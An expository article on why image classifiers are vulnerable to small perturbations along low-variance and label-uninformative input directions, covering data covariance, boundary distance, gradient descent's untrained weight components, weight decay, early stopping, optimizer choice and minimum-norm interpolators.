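# Neural network sensitivity along low-variance and non-discriminative input directions

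## Input directions, variance and decision boundaries

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. Neural networks do this accurately on new images that resemble their training images, but a small, deliberately chosen change to an image often makes them mislabel it. The size of the change needed depends on its direction, meaning which pixels change and in what proportions. Sensitivity is especially puzzling along directions in which the training images hardly differ and along directions that carry no information about the label, because one might expect a trained network to ignore both.

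In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found experimentally that the image networks they tested barely responded to changes in uninformative directions. But in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that certain networks respond strongly to changes in directions along which their training data never varied. The two results hold under different conditions.

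### A pixel that is always black

MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, contains the simplest example of low-variance input directions. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers from 0 for the black background to 1 for full white ink. According to the description reprinted in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), the makers of the dataset shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed its centre of mass at the middle of the larger grid. The edges therefore stay mostly empty. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images.

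A simple classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the products, and answer "3" if the total is positive and "5" if it is negative. A corner pixel that is zero in every image in the collection adds nothing to the total, so its weight affects neither training nor test accuracy. But if that weight is positive and large enough, lightening the pixel in an image of a 5 pushes the total above zero, and the classifier answers "3", although any person still reads a 5.

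Real networks make this kind of error. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) shows an MNIST 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after slight changes to the background. Haldar et al. also trained a network on MNIST images with a constant grey frame, which adds pixels but no information. As the frame got wider, smaller changes were enough to make the network misclassify an image, until the effect levelled off.

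### Directions and variance

An image can be written as a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, one for each pixel value. $D$ is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An input direction is a vector $u$ of length 1 in the same space, and moving $x$ a distance $t$ along it gives $x + tu$. In MNIST, the direction that changes only a corner pixel has a 1 in that pixel's entry and 0 everywhere else. Moving along most directions changes every pixel at once, in fixed proportions. The position of an image along $u$ is the dot product $u \cdot x$.

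The variance of those positions over the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ measures how much the images differ along $u$. A single matrix, the data covariance, holds the variances for all directions:

$$C = \frac{z_1 z_1^\top + \dots + z_N z_N^\top}{N}$$

Here $z_i$ is the difference between image $x_i$ and the mean of all the training images, and the variance along $u$ is $u^\top C u$. The principal components are the unit eigenvectors $v$ of $C$, which satisfy $Cv = \lambda v$. They are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its component. By convention, they are ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest. A low-variance direction is one along which the training inputs vary little or not at all. The corner pixel is the extreme case because its row and column in $C$ contain only zeros, which makes it a principal component with eigenvalue zero.

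Because 65 pixels are black in every MNIST image, the images all lie in a linear subspace of at most 719 dimensions. A linear subspace that contains every training input and is smaller than the whole input space is called the data subspace, and a change perpendicular to it is called an off-manifold perturbation. By Pythagoras's theorem, such a change increases the image's distance from every other image in the data, whatever its class, so a 5 altered this way is farther from every 3 than it was before. Melamed and colleagues give this as the reason that an off-manifold perturbation of any size should not change the label.

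Few directions have a variance of exactly zero, but a great many come close. Melamed and colleagues counted how many principal components it takes to hold a given share of the total variance:

| Dataset | Input dimensions | Components holding 90% | Components holding 95% | Components sharing the last 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 | 631 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 | 2,856 |

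On CIFAR-10, the top 98 components have on average more than 500 times the variance of the bottom 2,856. Estimates of dimension that allow the data to lie on a curved surface are lower still, between 9 and 38 for the two datasets in Haldar and colleagues' comparison.

A standard network can give confident answers for inputs far outside the few directions in which photographs mostly vary. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) summarise a set of eigenvalues by the participation ratio, $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, which is 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero and $D$ when all $D$ are equal. For the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, the ratio is about 10. They then generated many inputs by starting from random noise and altering it step by step until a standard network assigned it to that class with more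 than 90% confidence. These inputs, most of which look like noise to a person, had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

Principal components differ between datasets, so experimenters often describe image directions in a fixed basis, the discrete cosine transform (DCT). Its directions are wave patterns that range from broad shading (low frequency) to pixel-by-pixel alternation (high frequency). These patterns roughly match the principal components of natural images, with most of the variance at low frequencies.

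### Decision boundaries and perturbations

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. With only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the classifier needs only one output $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. The boundary is then the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$.

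*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err even though a person would take it for a valid input. It defines the adversarial perturbation as the difference $\delta$ between that input and the original. How similar two inputs look to a person is hard to compute, so researchers limit the size of $\delta$ instead, usually in one of two norms. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The sup norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value.

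The size of a perturbation can depend heavily on which of these norms is used. The customary sup-norm limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel value's range. Changing one value by that amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.03, while changing all 3,072 values gives a norm of 1.74. An attacker under a sup-norm limit therefore gains a great deal by spreading the change over the whole image. Salvatore and colleagues report that attacks within this limit reduced a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 94.78% to 0%. Hendrycks (2016) found in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that such perturbations tend to put unusual weight on low-variance principal components, though on MNIST the black border pixels may be part of the reason.

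Clean training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network to minimise the average loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, a measure of how badly the output fits the label $y$, over unaltered training inputs. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause. In the formulation of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that is the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

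In practice, the training program attacks each image, then trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly. This makes the network more robust to attacks but less accurate on unaltered images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, this way on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 1. It correctly classified 54.86% of attacked test images and 82.90% of unaltered ones, compared with 93.03% of unaltered ones after clean training.

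Either kind of training can include weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the size of the weights, where $\lambda$ is a chosen constant, not an eigenvalue. With step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, in addition to the update from the data.

### How far away is the boundary?

The boundary distance of an input within a set of directions is the length of the smallest perturbation in that set that changes the predicted class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call this length the margin. Melamed and colleagues use "margin" for the label times the network's output, which is better called the output margin. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier doubles its output margin without moving its boundary.

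For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the boundary distance has a simple formula. Suppose the perturbation $\delta$ must lie in a subspace $S$. To reach the boundary it has to satisfy $w \cdot (x + \delta) = 0$, so $w \cdot \delta = -\,w \cdot x$. Let $P_S(w)$ be the projection of $w$ onto $S$. The rest of $w$ is perpendicular to everything in $S$ and contributes nothing to the product, so $w \cdot \delta = P_S(w) \cdot \delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this product is at most $\|P_S(w)\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2$ in absolute value. Hence $\|\delta\|_2$ cannot be smaller than $|w \cdot x| / \|P_S(w)\|_2$, and a perturbation that points along $P_S(w)$, with the right sign, attains this value:

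$$\|\delta_S(x)\|_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|P_S(w)\|_2}$$

Strictly, the perturbation must be slightly larger to cross the boundary. If $S$ is the whole input space, the formula reduces to the ordinary distance from a point to a line or plane. If $S$ is a single direction $u$, the denominator is $|w \cdot u|$. If $w$ has no component in $S$, no perturbation in $S$, however large, changes the class.

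Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for every training input labelled +1 and −1 for every one labelled −1, so it separates the classes. The second is a border pixel that is always 0. With weights $w = (3, -4)$, the input $x = (1, 0)$ has output 3. The distance to the boundary is $3/3 = 1$ along the first coordinate and $3/4 = 0.75$ along the border pixel. If both coordinates can change, the distance is $3/\sqrt{9+16} = 0.6$, and the shortest perturbation is $(-0.36, 0.48)$, which changes the border pixel more than the first coordinate. Other weights on that pixel give the following distances.

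| Weight on the border pixel | Output on the two kinds of training input | Distance along the border pixel | Shortest distance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and −3 | infinite | 1.000 |
| −0.3 | 3 and −3 | 10 | 0.995 |
| −4 | 3 and −3 | 0.75 | 0.600 |
| −30 | 3 and −3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

All four classifiers give identical outputs on all the training data. The formula does not restrict pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not restrict them in their measurements either, because they want to locate the boundary and do not need valid images.

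If the boundary lies at distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$ along $k$ perpendicular directions, its distance $d$ within the subspace they span satisfies $1/d^2 = 1/d_1^2 + \dots + 1/d_k^2$, so it can be far away along each of many directions but close in their span. For example, if the boundary were 25 units away along each of the 631 low-variance components of MNIST, it would be only about 1 unit away in the subspace they form, the length of the change that turns one pixel from black to white. Random directions reveal little about how close the boundary is, because the component of $w$ along a typical random direction is only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the length of $w$. On CIFAR-10, the boundary of a linear classifier is therefore about 55 times farther away along a typical random direction than along the worst direction.

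Close to a given input, a neural network's output changes almost linearly, and the input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ takes the place of the weight vector $w$. As Wiyatno and colleagues describe, the DeepFool algorithm uses this linear approximation. It computes the gradient, steps to the point where the approximation puts the boundary, and repeats from there until the class changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues confine every step to a chosen subspace to estimate the distance to the boundary within it. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because the algorithm may miss a shorter perturbation.

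### Variance and information about the label

A direction is discriminative if an input's position along it helps predict the input's label. A single threshold need not separate the classes, which might alternate along the direction like stripes. Variance doesn't depend on labels, so a direction with a thousandth of the total variance may still separate the classes. Directions therefore fall into four cases, according to whether their variance is high or low and whether they are discriminative.

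| | Discriminative | Not discriminative |
|---|---|---|
| **High variance** | Inputs differ widely, and the differences predict the label. Example: ink at the centre of the image, for telling 0 from 1. The classifier should respond to this direction, and a modest weight is enough. | Inputs differ widely, whatever their label. Example: the thickness of the pen stroke. The classifier has to ignore this direction, or it will misclassify ordinary inputs. |
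| **Low variance** | Inputs differ slightly, and the slight differences predict the label. Example: a faint watermark on the images of one class. The classifier can use this direction only with a large weight, and can do without it if another direction also carries the label. | Inputs hardly differ, and any differences have nothing to do with the label. Example: the black border pixel. Accuracy requires nothing of the classifier here. Robustness requires a weight near zero. |

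If the two classes lie at +5 and −5 along an input direction, a weight of 0.2 gives outputs of +1 and −1, and an attacker has to move an input by 5 to reach the decision boundary. If the classes lie at +0.01 and −0.01, the same outputs require a weight of 100, and a move of 0.01 is enough. A classifier that relies only on a low-variance discriminative direction is therefore fragile, even if it is accurate.

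Suppose a classifier already outputs +1 or −1 based on other directions, and also has a weight on a direction unrelated to the label. If positions along that direction follow a bell curve with standard deviation 5, a weight of 0.2 adds noise of standard deviation 1 to the output and flips the class of about 16% of ordinary inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.01, even a weight of 20 adds noise of only 0.2 and flips fewer than one input in a million, but moving an input about 0.05 along that direction can then take it to the decision boundary. The loss of accuracy from a superfluous weight therefore depends on the weight times the spread of the data, but the loss of robustness depends only on the weight.

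Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention a common belief that a successful classifier should be invariant to non-discriminative information. Requiring accuracy is enough to enforce this invariance along high-variance directions, but not along low-variance ones. The classifier's weight on low-variance directions depends on how the training procedure selects among classifiers that fit the data equally well.

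## Why gradient descent leaves some weights untrained

Gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves a linear classifier's weight at its initial value along any direction that is missing from the training data. Along directions where the data varies only slightly, the weight changes, but often too slowly to matter.

### Every update is a sum of training inputs

Gradient descent starts from initial weights $w_0$, usually small random numbers, and repeatedly takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the training loss, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$. For a linear predictor with output $w \cdot x$, the gradient is

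$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell'(w \cdot x_i,\, y_i)\; x_i$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the output. Because $\ell'$ is a single number, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every input, each term of the sum has no component along $u$, so $u \cdot w$ never changes, however long training runs. This part of $w$ is the untrained weight component. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of such directions a frozen subspace.

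The argument holds for any differentiable loss and any labels. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of inputs, and for momentum, which averages past gradients. It applies to the first layer of a neural network because the gradient for each hidden neuron is again a weighted sum of inputs. Melamed and colleagues build their theorems on this fact.

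A weight can receive a gradient even when its input has zero variance. A pixel with the same grey value in every image, for example, adds a constant to the output, and training can adjust that constant by changing the pixel's weight. The rest of this section assumes that the inputs have mean zero, so an input with zero variance is always zero and its weight receives no gradient.

### How fast each component learns

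For squared loss, $L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, the speed of learning along each direction has an exact formula. Suppose that some weights $w^*$ fit the data perfectly, so that $y_i = w^* \cdot x_i$. Substituting this into the gradient gives $\nabla L(w) = C(w - w^*)$, where $C$ is the data covariance. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides of the update then gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - \eta C)(w_t - w^*)$$

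Let $e_j(t)$ be the component of the error $w_t - w^*$ along the principal component $v_j$. Since $C v_j = \lambda_j v_j$,

$$e_j(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_j)^t \, e_j(0)$$

Each component of the error shrinks at its own rate, which depends only on the variance of the data along it. Where the variance is zero, any weight fits, and $w^*$ can be taken to have weight zero there, the most robust value. With $\eta = 1$, 1,000 steps and an initial error of 1 along every component, the formula gives:

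| Variance $\lambda$ | Error after 1,000 steps | Loss from this component at the start | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | below 0.0000000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the error vanishes in a single step, but at $\lambda = 0.0001$ removing 99% of it takes about 46,000 steps. Larger steps help little, because the error along the top component grows if $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance.

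The last two columns show why the leftover weight usually goes unnoticed. The training loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j e_j^2$, so each squared error counts in proportion to the variance along its direction. The test loss has the same form if new inputs have the same covariance. But the leftover weight does cause mistakes when the training set is too small. A hundred MNIST images, for example, span at most 100 of the 784 dimensions, while new digits vary along many of the others. Advani and Saxe showed that the initial weights then affect test error permanently. *Minnorm training*, a 2018 paper, likewise found that the test error of over-parameterized linear networks grew with the scale of their initial weights.

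The leftover weight still reduces robustness. If $w$ fits the data exactly, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and the worst-case loss is $\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) derived this expression in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* and split the squared norm into a part that the data determines and a part left over from the random initialization. This leftover part adds up over all the unused directions.

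For MNIST, a common random initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/784. The leftover weights on the 65 pixels that are always black have an expected squared length of 65/784, or about 0.08. If training also left the weights on the 631 lowest-variance components almost unchanged, their expected squared length would be about 0.80, and their length about 0.9. An image with output 1 would then be about 1.1 from the decision boundary, measured within the span of those components.

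### Changing the leftover weight

The simplest remedy for a linear model is to initialize its weights at zero. An untrained component then stays at zero, and a low-variance component moves slowly towards its target. Dividing a random initialization by ten makes the untrained weight ten times smaller.

Networks with hidden layers cannot start at exactly zero, because their neurons would get no useful gradient, and the scale of their random start affects robustness. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, showed that an improperly scaled start can worsen robustness in "lazy" training, where the weights stay close to their initial values. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, tested mostly networks that classify the nodes of graphs and found robustness gaps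 of up to 50% between initialization methods. They also derived an upper bound on the damage an attack can do, which grows with the norm of the initial weights and the number of passes through the data. However, the bound treats all directions alike, and in the linear model above, longer training can only shrink what remains of the random start.

Weight decay removes the leftover even where the data provides no gradient. Write $\mu$ for its coefficient, to keep $\lambda$ for variance. The update along a principal component with target weight $w_j^*$ becomes

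$$w_j(t+1) = (1 - \eta\lambda_j - \eta\mu)\, w_j(t) + \eta\lambda_j w_j^*$$

At $\lambda_j = 0$, weight decay multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\mu$ at each step. With $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.001$, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.0005$, halving it takes about 14,000 steps, so a short training run may leave much of it in place. Weight decay also keeps the weight from reaching its target $w_j^*$ when $\lambda_j > 0$. The weight settles at $\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \mu} w_j^*$, which for $\mu = 0.001$ is 99.9% of the target at $\lambda_j = 1$ but only 9% at $\lambda_j = 0.0001$. If the label depends on that low-variance component, the predictor captures little of the dependence.

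Adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect under squared loss. If each training input receives fresh noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in every direction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(w \cdot (x + \xi) - y\big)^2 = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + s^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The extra term is a weight decay penalty with $\mu = s^2$. The noise makes the black pixel vary independently of the label, so training pushes its weight to zero. Nar and Sastry (2019) point out in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* that this equivalence fails for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If the noisy classes remain linearly separable, larger weights keep lowering that loss, whereas weight decay would limit their size.

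Gradient descent can train a two-layer network along very few input directions even when the data varies along all of them. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) studied inputs with one dominant direction and a background of very unequal variances. They proved that the first-layer gradient is close to a sum of two rank-one matrices. A single gradient step therefore changes every hidden neuron's weights mainly within the same plane in input space. Weight decay and input noise change the balance between the two matrices.

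### Stopping early

After $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, a linear predictor's weight along a component with variance $\lambda$ has reached a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$ of its target. With a learning rate of $\eta = 1$ and 1,000 steps, that fraction is 100% at $\lambda = 1$, 63% at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 10% at $\lambda = 0.0001$. Full training with weight decay of 0.001 gives similar fractions of 99.9%, 50% and 9%. Early stopping thus acts like weight decay with a coefficient of about $1/(\eta t)$.

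Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, used this correspondence to measure how early stopping affects robustness. For normally distributed inputs and attacks of limited Euclidean length, they proved that some stopping time always gives a worst-case error within a factor of 1.69 of the best possible for a linear predictor. Training to convergence can be arbitrarily worse. Suppose the label depends only on a direction with variance 0.0001, with a true weight of 100. The labels then have a standard deviation of 1, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can shift the perfectly trained predictor's output by 10, giving a squared error of 100. A predictor that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1.

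The guarantee depends on how the attack is measured. If an attacker can make larger changes in some directions than in others, and those directions are not the ones with low variance, gradient descent may not produce a robust predictor at any point in training. To address this, Scetbon and Dohmatob rescale the inputs to match the attack before training.

The guarantee also depends on the weights starting at zero. If they start at random values, stopping earlier leaves more of those values in place. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) solves a linear model with a random start, noisy labels and two levels of variance. The high-variance directions reveal the true signal first, and noise from the low-variance directions can later hide it. Stopping between these two stages helps only if the variances differ enough. Directions with no variance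 add permanent noise, which shortens the period in which stopping helps. The paper measures whether the signal can be recovered from the weights and does not test attacks.

Noisy labels make convergence harmful for another reason. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that a regression method that fits noisy labels exactly cannot achieve the best possible robustness. An attacker can move an input onto a nearby training point, where the fitted function reproduces that point's noise. More training data can make this worse, because it puts more training points within the attacker's reach. Their theorem assumes that the inputs fill the space, so the effect does not require low-variance directions.

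Longer training can still be the better choice for classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), Haldar, Xing and colleagues found large gains in robustness from long training and from second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss to speed up learning along the slow directions. In their setting, the classes overlap along the high-variance directions, so the classifier needs the low-variance directions to separate the classes.

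### Optimizers that rescale the gradient

Plain gradient descent doesn't change an untrained component of the weights, but some popular optimizers do. Adam and RMSProp divide the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of its size. Ma and colleagues analysed a simplified version, sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an image has two pixels and all training inputs are multiples of $(2, 1)$. The gradient is then also a multiple of $(2, 1)$, but its signs form the vector $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, which has a component along $(1, -2)$. Training therefore changes the weights along a direction in which the data never varied. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight doesn't change, because its gradient is exactly zero.

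Ma and colleagues tested this on data whose three input directions had variances of 0.01, 0.0025 and 0. Gradient descent left the weight on the third direction at its starting value of 0.02. Sign gradient descent also fitted the data almost perfectly, but its worst-case loss was 1.146 times that of gradient descent, which implies that its third weight had grown to about 4.3.

They then trained image networks on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar, but the SGD networks were the most robust on all seven. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy averaged over random noise and adversarial attacks was 55.7% for SGD, 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp. Noise confined to the lowest frequencies hurt all three about equally. As the frequency rose, noise soon had almost no effect on the SGD networks, while the Adam and RMSProp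 networks on CIFAR-100 remained vulnerable over much of the range. The SGD networks' near-invariance to this noise is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because random noise rarely points in the direction that would hurt accuracy most.

Muon, a newer optimizer, equalizes the gradient differently, by treating each layer's gradient as a matrix and setting all its nonzero singular values to one. Directions with a weak signal then get steps as large as those with a strong one. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained with Muon classified corrupted photographs more accurately than networks trained with Adam or SGD. It also proved that, in a simplified one-layer problem, Muon reaches larger output margins at the same training loss. It did not test adversarial attacks. Muon should speed up learning along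 low-variance directions, but it cannot remove an untrained component, because its update to the first layer still lies in the span of the training inputs.

### Persistency of excitation

Control engineers met the same problem when estimating the unknown parameters of a machine from its behaviour. If the machine settles into a steady state, many parameter values predict that state equally well, and the estimates stop improving before they are correct. The signals that reach the parameters have to keep varying in every direction, a requirement called persistency of excitation. For a signal $\phi(t)$, the condition is that there are positive constants $a$, $b$ and $T$ such that, at every time $t$,

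$$a I \preceq \int_t^{t+T} \phi(s)\phi(s)^\top ds \preceq b I$$

This means all eigenvalues of the matrix in the middle lie between $a$ and $b$. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) uses this condition to show that parameters converge exponentially fast to the true optimum. For a linear predictor trained on a fixed dataset, the condition requires every eigenvalue of the data covariance to be positive. A pixel that is black in every image violates the condition, and a low-variance direction satisfies it only with a tiny $a$, so convergence is slow.

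Nar and Sastry give an example in which the excitation fades. The input $x = 1$ has target $y = 1$, so the correct weight is 1, but $x$ and $y$ both halve after every step of gradient descent. With a step size of 0.5 and an initial weight of zero, the weight converges to about 0.58. The training error still goes to zero because $x$ and $y$ shrink to zero, which also removes the gradient that would correct the weight.

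Gradient descent may leave weights untrained inside deep networks, because the activations that each hidden layer receives from the layer before can become low-dimensional during training even if the inputs are not. An extreme version has been proved for single-output deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. If gradient descent with weight decay converges from a random start, every weight matrix has rank 1, so each hidden layer's activations depend on the input through a single number. With cross-entropy loss, the same holds in the limit without weight decay, provided that the classes are linearly separable and the weights converge in direction.

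The theorems prove that excitation is lost, but they don't prove that harmful weights remain. With weight decay, a rank-1 matrix has no weight left on the unexcited directions. Without weight decay, the leftover weights become negligible relative to the others, which grow without limit. The argument that leftover weights harm real networks therefore depends on experiments.

Nar and Sastry trained a four-layer network to tell horses from planes in CIFAR-10. For each image, their algorithm found the perturbations that raised and lowered the output most, then trained the network to give the correct answer under both. Perturbing only the input greatly increased the boundary distance for training images but not for test images. Perturbing the signals entering every layer increased it for both. This fits their explanation, but perturbing every layer also regularizes the network more strongly, which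 might help for other reasons.

Weight decay may have a drawback in deep networks that the linear model does not predict. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with more weight decay had lower-dimensional internal representations. Attacks on them also correlated more strongly with the pattern expected when features share the same few dimensions and interfere with one another. The experiment did not measure distance to the decision boundary, so it does not show whether the networks became easier to fool.

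## Least-squares and minimum-norm predictors along small-eigenvalue directions

Training a linear predictor to convergence removes the influence of its initial weights along every direction in which the data varies, even slightly, but it can add unwanted weight along low-variance directions. If the labels contain noise, the predictor fits the noise along with the signal, and the resulting errors in its weights are largest along the directions in which the data varies least.

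### How label noise becomes weight error

Suppose the $n$ training labels are $y_i = w^* \cdot x_i + \xi_i$, where the noise terms $\xi_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A label need not be wrong to count as noisy, because anything about it that a linear function cannot express has much the same effect. Least squares picks the weights $\hat w$ with the smallest average squared residual. If every eigenvalue of the data covariance $C$ is positive, there is exactly one solution, and setting the gradient to zero gives

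$$C(\hat w - w^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i x_i$$

Along the principal component $v_j$, the left side is $\lambda_j(\hat w_j - w_j^*)$. The right side is an average of the noise terms, each multiplied by the position $v_j \cdot x_i$ of its input. Its variance is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_i (v_j \cdot x_i)^2 = \sigma^2\lambda_j/n$. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ divides the variance by $\lambda_j^2$, so

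$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_j}$$

The ordinary test error multiplies each squared weight error by the variance of the data along its direction. The product is $\lambda_j \cdot \sigma^2/(n\lambda_j) = \sigma^2/n$, the same for every direction. But a perturbation of an input meets the weight error at full size. With $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$:

| Variance $\lambda$ | Typical weight error | Contribution to test error | Change in output from a push of 0.1, due to the weight error |
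|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two directions contribute equally to test error, but an input change of the same size moves the prediction ten times as far along the second. The variance of the estimated weight does not depend on the true weight $w_j^*$, so noise puts weight on directions that are uninformative about the label as readily as on informative ones. On CIFAR-10, the top 98 components have on average more than 500 times the variance of the bottom 2,856. A direction with the bottom group's average variance would therefore get a weight error more than 20 times that of a direction with the top group's average variance.

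Gradient descent fits this noise slowly, at the same rate as it learns the signal along each component. With a step size of 1, it fits 63% of the noise along a direction of variance 0.01 after 100 steps. Longer training therefore reduces the remaining effect of the random initialization but fits more of the noise.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay, multiplies the fitted weight $\hat w_j$ by $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j + \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the weight decay coefficient. With $\mu = 0.1$, the typical noise in the weight falls from 1 to 0.09 along the direction of variance 0.01, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 along the direction of variance 1. Weight decay also shrinks the true weight's contribution to the fitted weight, to 9% of its original value along the low-variance direction. If the true weight is 1, this shrinkage adds 0.008 to the test error, less than the 0.01 that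 noise added without weight decay. If the true weight is 10, the shrinkage adds 0.83.

### Adversarial risk

A perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ changes a linear predictor's output by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker who wants the largest squared error picks the direction of $w$ and the sign that adds to the error already there. The adversarial risk is therefore

$$R_\epsilon(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big(|w \cdot x - y| + \epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2$$

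*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for any norm. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the formula uses the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, instead of $\|w\|_2$.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, measure error against the noiseless label $w^* \cdot x$. They show that the adversarial risk lies between $R_0 + \epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ and twice that amount, where $R_0$ is the ordinary error. A predictor with small ordinary error is therefore robust exactly when its weight vector is short. In least squares, noise adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_j 1/\lambda_j$ to the expected squared length of $w$, and the smallest eigenvalues dominate this sum.

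### Benign overfitting

When there are more input dimensions than training inputs, many weight vectors usually fit all the labels exactly, including their noise. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero, converges to the shortest of these vectors, called the minimum-norm interpolator. This interpolator can predict new inputs well despite fitting the noise, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang proved that under the conditions where this occurs, the interpolator becomes arbitrarily vulnerable to attack.

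For example, take $n = 100$ inputs and label noise of variance 1. One direction has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. Another 10,000 directions, the tail, have variance 0.0001 each and true weights of zero. The tail part of each input has a length of about 1, because the total tail variance is $T = 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$. In so many dimensions, the tail parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so each training input has a tail direction that the others barely share. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise $\xi_i$ in each label by adding about $\xi_i/T$ times that input's tail part to the weights.

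A new input barely overlaps with any of these private directions, so the stored noise adds only about $n\sigma^2/10{,}000 = 0.01$ to the ordinary error. But the stored pieces, being nearly perpendicular, add up to a squared length of about $n\sigma^2/T = 100$. An attacker can move an input along their sum. For perturbations of length 0.1, the formulas give approximately:

| Predictor | Ordinary error | Length of weights | Adversarial risk |
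|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.02 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Ridge regression with $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
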